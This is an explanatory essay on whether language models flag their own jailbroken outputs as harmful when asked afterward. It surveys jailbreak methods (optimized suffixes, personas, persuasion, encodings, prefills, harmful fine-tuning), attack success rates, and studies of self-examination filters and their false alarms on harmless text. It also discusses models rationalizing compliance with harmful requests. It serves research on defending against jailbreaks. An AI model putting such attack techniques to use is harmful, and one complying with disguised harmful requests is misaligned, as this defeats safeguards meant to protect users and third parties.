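# Whether language models judge their own jailbroken outputs as harmful when asked afterward

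## How jailbreaks and self-examination work

A jailbreak is an input or intervention that gets a safety-trained language model to produce content it would normally refuse. Self-examination means giving the finished text back to the same model, usually in a new conversation, and asking whether it is harmful. Models often answer yes, and researchers first used that answer to filter outputs. The model may have detected the harm while writing and continued anyway, or it may judge the text harmful later only because the question gives it a different input. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing how a model produces text.

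### Writing token by token, and learning to refuse

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it uses all the text so far (the developer's instructions, the user's message and any of the answer already written) to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, π(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎) is the model's probability for token number *t* of the answer, given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. The choice of token is usually partly random, and a setting called temperature controls how random, so the same request can produce a refusal on one run and an answer on the next.

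The model therefore processes its own earlier words like any other input. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) point out in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that a model typically has no explicit way to distinguish tokens it sampled from tokens someone else supplied. If an answer opens with agreement, the model will probably keep agreeing, whoever wrote the opening.

Developers first train a model to predict a huge body of text and then train it to follow instructions. They also give it safety training, which uses both imitation of good example answers and reinforcement learning that rewards the answers human raters, or other models used in their place, rate more highly. Among other things, the model learns to refuse certain requests.

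In the models of a few years ago, safety training mainly affected the first few words of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model, and 96.1% of its answers began with one of two stock refusal phrases. The base version of the model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When they forced its answers to begin with a refusal phrase, that share fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. So a few opening words could account for most of the visible difference between a safe model and an unsafe one. They also started the safety-trained models' answers with tokens from a harmful answer. As they added more of these tokens, the models went from almost never finishing the answer harmfully to doing so more than half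 the time. Qi and colleagues argue that training seldom covers this situation because people don't naturally write examples that start harmfully and then turn into a refusal, and because a model that always refuses at the first word is never penalized for what it would have written later.

Developers can train models to stay safe deeper into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a staged form of training that pushed down unsafe tokens about 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did at positions 20 to 100 of the answer, and held up better against prefilled openings. The aim of training has also shifted. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) write in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that ChatGPT's models traditionally learned to comply fully or refuse outright, depending on the user's intent, and that this approach is brittle when a prompt obscures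 the intent. The replacement, which OpenAI built into GPT-5, focuses on whether the output is safe, which is fairly close to the question a model answers when it examines its own output.

### Types of jailbreak

Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, sort the attacks that work through prompts alone into seven families, and people with more access to a model have further options. Six types cover most of what matters here:

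- An optimized suffix is a string that an algorithm tunes and appends to a harmful request, usually to make an agreeing first phrase more probable; *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) describes such strings as unintelligible, unlike handwritten prompts.
- Templates and personas wrap the request in a role or a story in which the usual limits seem not to apply.
- Persuasion supplies reasons to comply, such as a claim of authority, an emergency or an appeal to sympathy.
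- Encodings put the request into a cipher, a distorted spelling or a rare language that the model can still decode.
- A prefill places text at the start of the model's own answer, which the model then continues.
- Changes to the weights alter the model itself: Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 100 harmful examples, and after six small updates its rate of harmful answers had gone from 1.5% to 87.9%.

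Why do such different things all work? Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two failure modes of safety training.

In *competing objectives*, the model puts another aim from its training, such as following instructions or continuing a text naturally, ahead of safety. Wei and colleagues tested this by changing one detail of an attack at a time, and found that the details that mattered were those that made refusing conflict with the other aims. When a prompt told GPT-4 to begin with a particular agreeable opening, it gave on-topic answers to 22% of 32 harmful requests, compared with 6% when the required opening was a bland greeting. A set of rules that excluded common refusal words succeeded on 25%, while the same rules reversed succeeded on none.

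In *mismatched generalization*, the model can understand an input that its safety training does not cover. Encoded requests are the clearest case. A large model learns common encodings from its training text, but its safety training probably contained few or no encoded requests to refuse. One encoding attack got harmful answers from GPT-4 on 34% of the requests and from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo on 3%. Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to the weaker model's inability to follow the encoded text.

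Those success rates are for models from early 2023, but *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still uses the distinction as its working framework. The distinction remains a hypothesis. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the internals of GPT-4 or Claude and claimed only indirect confirmation, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the reasons for these failures as insufficiently understood. Real attacks also often combine both modes. The distinction still matters for self-examination, because if another aim overrode safety, the model may well have registered the harm. If safety training never covered that kind of input, there may have been no conflict between aims, and a judge that later sees the answer in plain English is simply working with a more familiar kind of text.

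### Asking the model afterward

In an invented exchange from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a user asks for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends a fictional app called VeryEasyHack. Suppose a jailbreak produced this answer. To run a self-examination, a tester pastes the answer into a new conversation with the same model, along with a question. In *LLM Self Defense* (2023), Phute, Helbling and colleagues asked "Does the following text contain harmful content" and told the model to reply with one of two fixed phrases, one meaning yes and the other no. One would expect a yes for the wifi answer. If the procedure serves as a filter, the software then withholds the answer from the user. Phute and colleagues found that two models of the time flagged nearly all of their own harmful answers.

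The second conversation runs on a *fresh instance* of the model. It has the same weights (the billions of numbers set during training) as the instance that complied, so it has everything the model learned about harm. It doesn't have the request, persona, suffix or prefill unless the tester pastes them in. It also lacks the internal computations from the first run, so it has no memory of writing the output. Its input is a passage about a wifi app and a question about that passage. Unless the tester mentions where the passage came from, the input would be the same if someone else had written the passage.

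Testers can instead ask the model to judge its answer in the original conversation, where the whole jailbreak is still part of the input, or show the fresh instance the request along with the answer. If the attack changed the model's weights, a fresh instance of that model has the same changes, so the tester has to choose whether the altered or the original model should be the judge.

### Three rates

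Suppose a tester sends a model 100 jailbreak attempts. Forty of them produce a harmful answer, and the other sixty end in a refusal or something else harmless. A fresh instance then judges all 100 texts. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Judge calls it harmful | Judge calls it harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Harmless texts | 6 | 54 | 60 |

The *true-positive rate* is the share of harmful texts that the judge calls harmful, here 36 of 40, or 90%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless texts that the judge calls harmful, here 6 of 60, or 10%. The *attack success rate* is the share of attacks that end with a harmful answer reaching the user. Without a filter, it is 40 of 100, or 40%. If the software withholds everything the judge flags, only the four harmful answers the judge missed reach the user, and the rate drops to 4%.

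A true-positive rate means little on its own, because a judge that answers "harmful" to everything scores 100%. In one of the set-ups that Phute and colleagues tried, Llama 2 wrongly flagged an answer about how to open a spreadsheet. Such false alarms matter more in ordinary use, where harmful answers are rare. If 10 of 10,000 answers are harmful, a judge that flags 90% of harmful answers and 10% of harmless ones will flag 9 harmful answers and 999 harmless ones.

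Another weakness of the attack success rate is that it depends on a grader to decide which answers were harmful. The grader (so called here to distinguish it from the later judge) may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, stress that the grader is often a highly imperfect stand-in for the criteria researchers care about. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, showed how imperfect by running eight attacks on three open models. Translating requests into rarely used languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but only 2.7% of the time when a language model graded the answers for how specific and convincing they were. In 31 of the 50 answers they examined from one model, the model had merely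 translated the request back into English.

An attack's success rate also depends on the number of attempts. If each independent try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ, so an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 tries. An attack success rate is hard to interpret unless the grader and the number of attempts are reported with it.

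A careless grader also distorts the judge's score. If the grader labels a harmless translation "harmful" and the judge later correctly calls it harmless, the tester wrongly records that the judge missed a harmful output.

### Where the idea came from

Self-examination grew out of two lines of work at the AI company Anthropic in 2022. Bai and colleagues wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts that people, and later a model, had written to draw out harmful content. After the model answered, they added an instruction to the same conversation telling it to identify how its last response was harmful. In the wifi example, the model's critique is that hacking into someone's network invades their privacy and may be illegal. They then told the model to rewrite its response without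 the harmful content, and used the rewrites as training data.

This differs from judging a jailbroken output, although the model does criticize its own harmful answer. The model had been trained only to be helpful, so there was no safety training for a jailbreak to defeat. The instruction also assumed the answer was harmful. A model that finds fault whenever it is asked to will criticize any answer, and Bai and colleagues observed that their largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. Their better evidence that models can identify harm comes from a separate test, in which models chose the better of two responses in 438 comparisons, many about subtle harms. The large models performed nearly as well as systems trained on several hundred thousand human preferences.

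Kadavath and colleagues tested whether models could judge the truth of their own answers, rather than their harm. After a model answered a question, a new prompt showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. The researchers then measured the probability the model gave to "true". For their largest model, answers that scored above 50% were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. Without worked examples in the prompt, however, the scores tended to hover around 50%, and models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them. As models grew, their judging improved relative to their answering, which fits the common intuition that checking an answer is easier than producing one. A model can therefore detect a mistake when judging its answer even if it didn't detect it while writing.

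Kadavath and colleagues also distinguished whether a proposed answer is true from whether the model knows the answer. The first is a question about the world, even when the model itself proposed the answer. The second is a question about the model, and they studied it by separately training the model to predict its own success. The same distinction applies to jailbreaks. A model asked whether its jailbroken output is harmful is answering a question about the text. Inferring from that answer what the model registered while producing the text requires a further argument.

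## The argument from later detection to knowing compliance

Phute and colleagues put a strong claim in the subtitle of their paper, that language models "know they are being tricked". Their evidence is that models flag their own harmful answers afterward. Knowing compliance is the hypothesis that a model registered the harm while it was answering and answered anyway, and it takes several steps to get there from a later verdict:

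1. Asked afterward, the model reliably calls its harmful outputs harmful and its harmless outputs harmless.
2. The later judge and the complying model are the same in the respects that matter.
3. The judge evaluates the thing that was at issue when the model complied.
4. The complying model had already registered the harm.
5. What it registered could have guided its answer.

Therefore, the model recognized the harm and complied anyway.

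Self-examination directly tests only premise 1. Premises 2 and 3 are meant to extend the result back to the moment when the model complied. Suppose a user got the wifi-hacking answer by asking for the next scene of a burglary story. The fresh instance that judges the answer has the same weights but no story in its input, so it may process the same words differently. It also has a different task, which is to judge whether the passage is harmful rather than to write what happens next in the scene.

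Even if the first three premises hold, premise 4 doesn't follow, because a model that can detect harm may not do so every time. Premise 4 needs evidence from the time of compliance, or a reason to think that a model able to detect harm always does so as it writes. Premise 5 is needed to justify the word "anyway". If the model detected the harm too late to affect the answer, or in a part of the computation that doesn't influence its choice of words, it didn't override anything.

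The argument also depends on all five premises, so someone who gives each an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together a chance of about 33% (0.8⁵). The conclusion could still be true if the argument fails, since direct evidence for premises 4 and 5 would support it even if nobody had tried self-examination.

Premise 1 looks like the safest of the five, but a judge's good general record may not be enough to support it. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) gives an invented example in which an AI agent decides which of its conclusions to keep and separately assesses whether each is justified. The self-assessment is right in 920 of 1,000 cases. In 101 of the 1,000, however, the agent keeps a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects, and the self-assessment is wrong in 57 of those. The agent decides partly on the basis of information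 that the self-assessment lacks, so the disagreements are concentrated where the self-assessment is wrong. Jailbroken outputs that a model later condemns are similar disagreements, since the model first wrote the text and then rejected it. A judge with an excellent record on ordinary text could do worse on these outputs, so testers have to measure its reliability on independently graded answers to jailbreak attempts, including harmless answers.

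### Three meanings of "recognize"

The conclusion says that the model "recognized" the harm, which could mean that it had:

- a stated verdict: the model says the text is harmful when someone asks;
- an internal harm signal: its activations contain a pattern from which the harmfulness of the text can be read;
- a signal that influences action: such a pattern makes a difference to what the model writes.

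Agolli draws nearly the same distinction among the information a system contains, the information that shapes its conclusions, and the information it can use to assess itself.

The burglary story shows how these can separate. The model might process the request purely as plot, with no internal harm signal, while a fresh instance that sees only the passage calls it harmful. Or a probe might read harm from the activations as the model writes, although strengthening or weakening that pattern wouldn't change a word, and the model might later call the passage harmless because it is fiction. In a third version, the model leaves the name of the hacking app out of the scene, and researchers find that it puts the name back in when they suppress the harm signal. The signal clearly influenced the writing, even if the model later calls the scene harmless. (A signal has to exist to influence anything,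 so the last meaning of "recognize" includes the internal signal. An internal signal needn't have any influence.)

There is some evidence that a model's reports can differ from the information in its internal states. Agolli cites an experiment on factual errors in which a classifier trained on a model's internal states separated its correct answers from its incorrect ones with a score of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's own assessment of its answers scored 0.74. This shows that such a gap is possible, but not that one exists for harm.

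Premise 1 is about stated verdicts, premise 4 is about an internal signal, and premise 5 is about influence. Using one word for all three makes the argument seem to have fewer steps than it does.

Agolli proposes two interventions to test for influence. The first alters an agent's internal signal and checks that its conduct changes while its self-assessment doesn't. The second alters the evidence available to the self-assessment and checks that the self-assessment changes while the conduct doesn't. For a jailbreak, researchers could strengthen the harm signal without changing the prompt and count refusals, then reword the later question without changing the answer. If refusals depend on the signal and the model's later verdict depends on the wording, the two have separate causes, and the verdict is poor evidence about the signal.

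### Rival explanations

A model can produce conflicting outputs simply because it received two different prompts. Agolli argues that such a conflict alone is no reason to say the model went against its own judgment. Asking a model to examine its own output usually changes the prompt in several ways at once.

When a model is asked about its output later, the persuasive context, such as a claimed emergency or a persona, may be gone. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that persuasion sometimes made models represent a harmful request internally as harmless, though some other jailbreaks weakened refusal without changing the internal representation of harm. Some evidence suggests that the context doesn't always have to be removed for models to recognize harm. *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (2024) found that models could identify both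 attacked inputs and outputs with high accuracy, even with adversarial suffixes attached. But these suffixes don't work by making an argument, and the models were explicitly asked to classify the text. The result is therefore limited evidence about persuasion, and it doesn't rule out that the question itself affected the models' judgment.

The model also didn't have the finished text when it complied, and an innocent-looking request can lead to an answer that looks harmful. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that internal signs of harm appeared during writing even when the prompt alone had produced none.

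Or the question itself may have raised the idea of harm. "Does this text contain harmful content?" directs the judge to a property that may have played no part in writing the text. Such prompt effects are possible, since Phute and colleagues found that moving the question from before the text to after it changed how often Llama 2 flagged harmless text as harmful.

Finally, the judge may be reacting to surface features. It may judge a passage containing "hack" and "password" harmful whether the passage helps a burglar or explains how to secure a router. Under the other three explanations, the judge can still detect harm even though the complying model did not. But if the judge is only matching vocabulary, premise 1 is false.

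All these explanations lead one to expect a verdict of "harmful", so the verdict can't do much to choose between them. In Bayesian terms, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds of one hypothesis against another by the ratio of the probabilities they give to that evidence:

P(K | V) / P(R | V) = [P(K) / P(R)] × [P(V | K) / P(V | R)]

Suppose the model's later verdict of "harmful" is 95% likely if it complied knowingly and 90% likely under a rival hypothesis. Someone who started at even odds should then move from 50% to about 51% for knowing compliance. Changing the conditions gives more informative evidence, because the hypotheses then predict different results.

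| Hypothesis | Later verdict | Inside the model as it complies |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing compliance | Stays "harmful" with the jailbreak in view, with a neutral question, and with the answer cut off after the point where the model registered the harm | A harm signal early enough to matter; strengthening it produces more refusals |
| The persuasive context was removed | "Harmful" becomes rarer when the tester pastes the jailbreak back in | A weaker harm signal than for the same request made plainly |
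| The finished text was not yet available | "Harmful" becomes rarer as the tester cuts the answer shorter | A harm signal that appears only once the harmful part is under way |
| The question raised the idea of harm | "Harmful" becomes rarer when the tester asks something open, such as what the text is for | Little or no harm signal until someone asks |
| The judge reacts to surface features | Harmless text with alarming words gets "harmful"; harmful text in bland words gets "harmless" | A signal, if any, that tracks vocabulary |

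These predictions hold only if other things are equal. A jailbreak left in the context could change the model's stated judgment of a text without changing what the model detects, for instance by giving it a persona that approves of everything. The hypotheses can also be true together, or for different attacks. For example, a persuasive argument may keep the model from detecting the harm, while a prefill does not.

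### The hurried clerk

The same problem comes up with people. A clerk has forty expense claims to stamp before five o'clock, and she stamps one that includes a hotel receipt dated June 31. The next morning, an auditor shows her the claim and asks whether it is fraudulent. She immediately says yes, because June has thirty days.

Her answer fits at least three different afternoons:

- She checked for a signature and never read the date.
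- She noticed the date just as the stamp came down.
- She saw that the claim was fraudulent and stamped it to clear her tray.

The clerk knowingly passed a fraudulent claim only if she noticed the fraud and stamped the form anyway to clear her tray. If she never read the date, she "knew" only in the sense that she knew how many days June has and could have spotted the problem, but she didn't apply that knowledge to the form. If she noticed as the stamp came down, she recognized the fraud too late for it to guide what she did. Her answer also depends on the auditor's question, since she might have said only "a hotel claim" if he had asked what the form was.

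The auditor can at least ask the clerk whether she saw the date yesterday, and she may remember. A fresh instance of a model has no such memory, so its verdict is closer to that of a colleague with the same training who finds the stamped form on the desk. The colleague can show that someone with that training can recognize the fraud. To learn what the clerk noticed, the auditor needs evidence from yesterday afternoon, such as a note she wrote or footage of her pausing over the date. For a model, researchers can look at activations recorded during compliance or at reasoning the model wrote before it answered.

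### Weakness of will

The clerk who knowingly stamps the form may seem to show weakness of will, or akrasia, which means acting freely and intentionally against one's own better judgment. The philosopher Donald Davidson gave the most influential modern account in 1970. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008), he counts an agent who does *b* as weak-willed if she does it intentionally, believes she could do *a* instead, and judges that *a* would be better, all things considered.

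Recognizing fraud isn't enough to meet that definition. If the clerk thinks keeping her job matters more than one false claim, stamping the form is consistent with her overall judgment, so she complies knowingly without being weak-willed. Likewise, it isn't puzzling when someone eats chocolate mousse while admitting that cereal would be healthier. Knowing compliance therefore requires less than weakness of will, and a later verdict of "harmful" doesn't show that the model ranked refusing above answering.

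In Davidson's account, practical reasoning starts with judgments of the form "in light of *r*, *a* is prima facie better than *b*", where *r* is a single consideration. Refusing is better in light of the harm, but answering is better in light of the user's instructions. This roughly matches the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues proposed as one cause of jailbreaks. Judging an output harmful therefore provides one consideration but doesn't settle whether refusing is better overall.

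Davidson holds that even a judgment that takes every consideration into account is still relative to those considerations. A detective can see that all the evidence points to one suspect and still not conclude that he did it. Davidson uses this distinction to allow for weakness of will, because he also holds that someone who unconditionally judges one action better than another will want to do it more, and will do it if she intentionally does either. Michael Bratman objected that people also act against unconditional judgments. In his example, Sam says that it would be best to stop drinking, means it, and keeps drinking.

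The moral philosopher R. M. Hare denied that real weakness of will is possible. In his view, some people who say "I ought to" and then freely do otherwise are using "ought" in inverted commas, to report what most people would say they ought to do. This is a serious possibility for language models, because their training gives them a great deal of information about what people call harmful. A model could use that information to answer "Is this harmful?" without the answer affecting what it does.

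Weakness of will also differs from talking oneself into something. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) defines the term as a model clearly understanding that a request is harmful, then rationalizing why it can still fulfill it. If the rationalization changes the model's overall assessment, the model is acting on its new assessment, and the fault is in the reasoning that led to the change.

Applying any of this literally would require settling whether models have intentions and judgments. The narrower question of whether a harm signal was present and could have changed the model's answer doesn't depend on that.

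### Information available for one task and not another

The clerk who never read the date had the information she needed but didn't use it. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, study cases in which a person can access information for one purpose but not another. In their example, if someone asks Jack how he knows his neighbor Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she lives in apartment 23-H, but he can't produce her name when asked who lives in 23-H. Neither "Jack believes that Ogden lives in 23-H" nor its denial predicts both responses.

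Elga and Rayo describe such people with an access table, which lists conditions and the information available under each. A table for the model in the burglary story might show that when the model judges the finished passage, it can use the fact that the passage helps someone break into a network, but when it continues the story, it can't. Information can also be available for an action but not for a judgment. One patient with a visual disorder couldn't report the angle of a slot or match it with a card in her hand, but she turned the card correctly when she put it through the slot.

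Elga and Rayo reject the rule that having access to information under some condition is enough for belief. They would ascribe a belief if the whole table predicts enough of the behavior that people associate with having it. A model that condemns a text when asked about it but writes it under a persona shows only some of the behavior associated with believing the text is harmful. Listing the conditions under which the model can access that information is therefore more informative than insisting on a yes or no answer to whether the model in the story believed the passage was harmful while writing it.

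*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) gives a mathematical version of the theory, which represents one state of mind as a family of probability assignments, each tied to a condition under which the agent makes choices. For example, with invented numbers, a model might give "this text is harmful" a probability of 0.95 when judging and 0.10 when writing fiction. On this picture, neither number is more the model's real opinion than the other.

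Fragmentation and weakness of will explain the same behavior in opposite ways. A weak-willed agent acts against a judgment that is available to her at the time, while a fragmented agent has the relevant information but can't use it for the task at hand. Fragmentation is therefore close to the reframing explanation, according to which the later verdict differs because the context, the question or the available text changed.

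An access table, however, is more a description than a mechanism. Elga and Rayo intend access tables to be neutral about what in the mind links information to conditions, and they warn that a table with overly specific conditions becomes a mere list of dispositions. For example, a table with a separate row for every jailbreak prompt would explain nothing. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz agrees that overlooking an easy checkmate is a problem of access, not ignorance, but he calls the idea that information is stored in separate fragments a crude simplification.

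### Why the remedies differ

What happened while the model was writing hardly matters for a filter, but developers who want the model itself to stop complying need to know whether and when it recognizes harm. If it fails to recognize harm in disguised requests, they can train it on more kinds of disguise. If the harm becomes visible only partway through an answer, they need to train it to stop partway through. If it already recognizes the harm in time, more training in recognition may achieve little, and they need to train it to refuse when it recognizes harm.

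Chua and colleagues tried this last remedy by training models so that their internal patterns for harm and for refusal became active together. They linked the patterns during both the prompt and the answer in progress, because some attacks delay the harm pattern until the model starts to write. Average attack success across four jailbreaks fell by a factor of 4.67 on Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 on Qwen-2.5-7B, two small open models. The training also included explicit refusals to harmful requests, so these reductions don't isolate the effect of linking the two patterns.

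A wrong diagnosis can also do damage. Agolli points out that conflicts that look alike may need opposite repairs, because an agent should sometimes give up what its self-assessment rejects and sometimes correct a mistaken self-assessment with better information. If a model writes a harmless guide to securing a router and later calls it harmful, training it to follow the later judgment would only teach it to refuse harmless requests.

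Research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to give in to users, suggests that the mix of failures can also vary between models. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) separates "uninformed deference", in which a model lacks the answer and defers to the user, from "true sycophancy", in which it can produce the right answer but gives way under pressure. For a Llama model, uninformed deference made up 41–42% of trials and true sycophancy 23–32%. For a GPT model, the shares were 14–15% and 17–19%. Teaching the Llama model more facts would address its more common failure, but for the GPT model true sycophancy was slightly more common.

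## How often models flag their own jailbroken outputs

The best-known figure for self-examination is 98%, from a small 2023 study. Phute and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 7B whether harmful answers they had produced were harmful, and each model flagged 49 out of 50. That isn't enough to establish premise 1 of the argument for knowing compliance, which also requires the model to judge harmless text to be harmless.

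### The original study

Phute and colleagues changed their study considerably between the first version (August 2023) and the last (May 2024). In the first version, an uncensored variant of the open model Vicuna answered 20 harmful and 20 harmless requests, and four other models judged the answers, so no model examined its own output. Anthropic's Claude flagged 19 of the 20 harmful answers and GPT-3.5 flagged 18. Neither flagged a harmless one.

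The other two judges, Google's Bard and Llama 2, sometimes declined to give a verdict. Llama 2 did so for 17 of the 40 texts, 14 of them harmful. Its accuracy was 80.9% if the researchers counted a refusal to judge as "harmful" and 60.9% if they left those texts out. Counting refusals as "harmful" is defensible because Llama 2 declined far more often when the text was harmful. But a refusal isn't a stated verdict, and it may come from the same tendency that makes a model turn down an alarming request.

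All four judges missed the same harmful text, which was written in response to a request for a tutorial on tricking people into doing things they don't want to do. The text recommended flattery, appeals to ego and empathy. Without the request, it reads like advice about getting along with people. Phute and colleagues labeled it harmful but acknowledged that it was ambiguous. Some answers are harmful mainly because of what the user wants to do with them, and a judge that sees only the answer will tend to miss these.

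Only the final version tests self-examination. It uses 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and both models judged all 200. When the question came after the text, each model flagged 98% of its own harmful answers. GPT-3.5 flagged none of its own harmless answers, while Llama 2 flagged 9% of its own.

Llama 2 was less accurate at judging GPT-3.5's answers (81.8%) than its own (94.6%). Its own answers may have been easier for any judge, so the gap isn't clear evidence that a model has special insight into its own writing. In the printed samples, Llama 2's answers are much blunter than GPT-3.5's. One GPT-3.5 sample, a speech that was supposed to threaten a minority group, mostly sounds like a conventional speech about national security and refers only to "a certain group."

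Neither accuracy figure is possible with 100 verdicts. A figure of 94.6% would fit 88 correct verdicts out of 93, so some verdicts seem to have been left out of the count. If seven are missing and all seven were mistakes, Llama 2's accuracy on its own answers would be 88%. That is still respectable, but the first version showed how much the treatment of missing verdicts can matter for this model.

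### Putting the question first

When Phute and colleagues put the question before the text instead of after it, keeping the model, the answers and the question's meaning the same, Llama 2 flagged 42% of its own harmless answers.

Chance probably doesn't explain the difference between Llama 2's false-positive rates. If the 9% rate with the question last was 4 out of 43, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 22%. The interval for the rate with the question first, 21 out of 50, runs from about 29% to 56%. Even if Llama 2 had wrongly flagged all seven texts that seem to be missing, its rate with the question last would have been 22%, about half the rate with the question first.

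It isn't clear why the order matters so much, especially since putting the question first might be expected to help. The end of the input often strongly influences what a model writes next. When the question came first, the input ended with a set of instructions or a piece of advice, and Llama 2 may have been responding to that text more than to the question. This is a guess, and GPT-3.5 didn't have the same trouble with false alarms.

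When the question comes last, a verdict of "harmful" from Llama 2 multiplies the odds that the text is harmful by 0.98/0.09, or about 11. When the question comes first, the factor can't be more than 1/0.42, or about 2.4, even if the model flagged every harmful text. Starting from even odds, the probability that the text is harmful would rise to 92% in the first case and at most 70% in the second. So how well Llama 2 recognizes its own harmful outputs depends on the prompt. Other researchers have found lower rates by changing the question itself.

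### Choosing the harmful examples

Phute and colleagues hand-picked the harmful answers behind the 98% for Llama 2, choosing explicitly harmful ones rather than using everything a jailbreak produced. This makes sense for a first test of a filter because it avoids arguments about what counts as harm, but it also removes the cases that a judge would find hardest.

As an invented example, suppose 60% of a model's jailbroken answers are blatant and the rest are more like the advice about flattery. If the judge flags 98% of the blatant answers and 60% of the others, its true-positive rate is about 83%, but a tester who keeps only the blatant answers will report 98%.

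The attack on Llama 2 may have made the outputs even easier for the judge to flag. The researchers gave the model the opening words of a compliant answer and had it complete them, which amounts to a prefill. In all six of the samples they print, these opening words are included in the answer and state its purpose. One sample is supposed to be a fake news story that would cause panic, but hardly anything after the opening in the printed excerpt would alarm anyone. If the judge also saw the openings, it could have flagged the texts from the first line alone.

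GPT-3.5's samples seem to come from a different type of attack, since one addresses a user who is writing about a spy character. So some of the fictional framing remained in the text, and GPT-3.5 still flagged nearly all of its harmful answers. This is mild evidence that traces of the original framing don't always mislead the judge, though the judge saw much less than the whole jailbreak.

Phute and colleagues also wanted to use optimized suffixes, but they couldn't reproduce the attack, and they cite a public bug report from someone else who had found it unstable. Their study therefore doesn't show how well models recognize answers obtained this way, although *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* later reported high accuracy with suffixes. In the abstract of the version they presented in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, they claim that the method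 reduces attack success to "virtually 0" against various types of attacks, which seems rather ambitious without results on suffixes.

The researchers also sorted some of the judges' verdicts by hand. This is necessary when a model answers a yes-or-no question with a paragraph, but it gives the researchers some discretion over the results. The numbers would be more convincing if a second person had sorted the same replies without knowing which texts were harmful.

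The harmless texts have a less obvious weakness. Llama 2's include an answer about how to open a spreadsheet. If the harmful texts are about poison and the harmless ones are about office software, a judge can get a nearly perfect score by noticing the topic. To check whether the judge recognizes harm itself, a tester needs harmless text about dangerous subjects, such as a news report about phishing or a refusal that repeats the request.

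### What 49 out of 50 can support

Even with a perfectly fair sample, 50 texts is not many. The usual quick way to calculate a 95% interval for 49 out of 50 gives a range of 94.1% to 101.9%, which can't be right. The Wilson interval is better suited to rates close to 0% or 100%. For an observed rate *p* in a sample of *n*, its ends are

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

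where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.98 and *n* = 50, this gives 89.5% to 99.6%. The judge may therefore miss one harmful answer in 250 or one in 10. If a tester found the same rate in 200 texts, the lower end would rise to about 95%.

GPT-3.5 raised no false alarms on 50 harmless texts, but this result has a similar margin of error and is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7%.

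The Wilson interval accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes that the 50 texts are a random sample of the texts of interest, but Llama 2's harmful answers weren't, because the ambiguous ones were left out. No interval can correct for that omission.

Llama 2's false alarms would be a problem in ordinary use. If 1% of 10,000 answers were harmful, a judge that flagged 98% of harmful answers and 9% of harmless ones, as Llama 2 did, would flag 98 harmful answers and 891 harmless ones. Only about one flag in ten would be right. With a false-positive rate of 42%, it would flag 4,158 harmless answers. A rate of 7%, which is possible given GPT-3.5's result, would still produce about 700 false alarms.

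In general, if a share *b* of all texts is harmful, the share of flags that are right is

TPR × *b* / [TPR × *b* + FPR × (1 − *b*)]

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. The argument for knowing compliance is about answers to jailbreaks, where *b* is much higher than 1%. If 40% of jailbreak attempts produce harmful answers, the same rates of 98% and 9% make about 88% of the flags right. This would be reassuring if the 9% still applied. But it came from ordinary harmless answers, and the harmless answers to jailbreak attempts are exactly the ones likely to contain alarming words. A judge that wrongly flagged 40% of those would be right about only 62% of its flags.

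### Later tests with small models

In *SafeBehavior*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison of their own defense with existing ones, including self-examination. For self-examination, they used Phute and colleagues' prompting strategy and tested it on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, against five types of attack. The table gives the attack success rate without a defense and with self-examination.

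| Type of attack | Qwen, none | Qwen, self-examination | Mistral, none | Mistral, self-examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized suffix | 44% | 0% | 64% | 0% |
| Nested fiction | 74% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Role-play with invented rules | 84% | 0% | 62% | 20% |
| Examples of compliance | 50% | 16% | 74% | 22% |
| Templates found by automated search | 34% | 8% | 24% | 28% |

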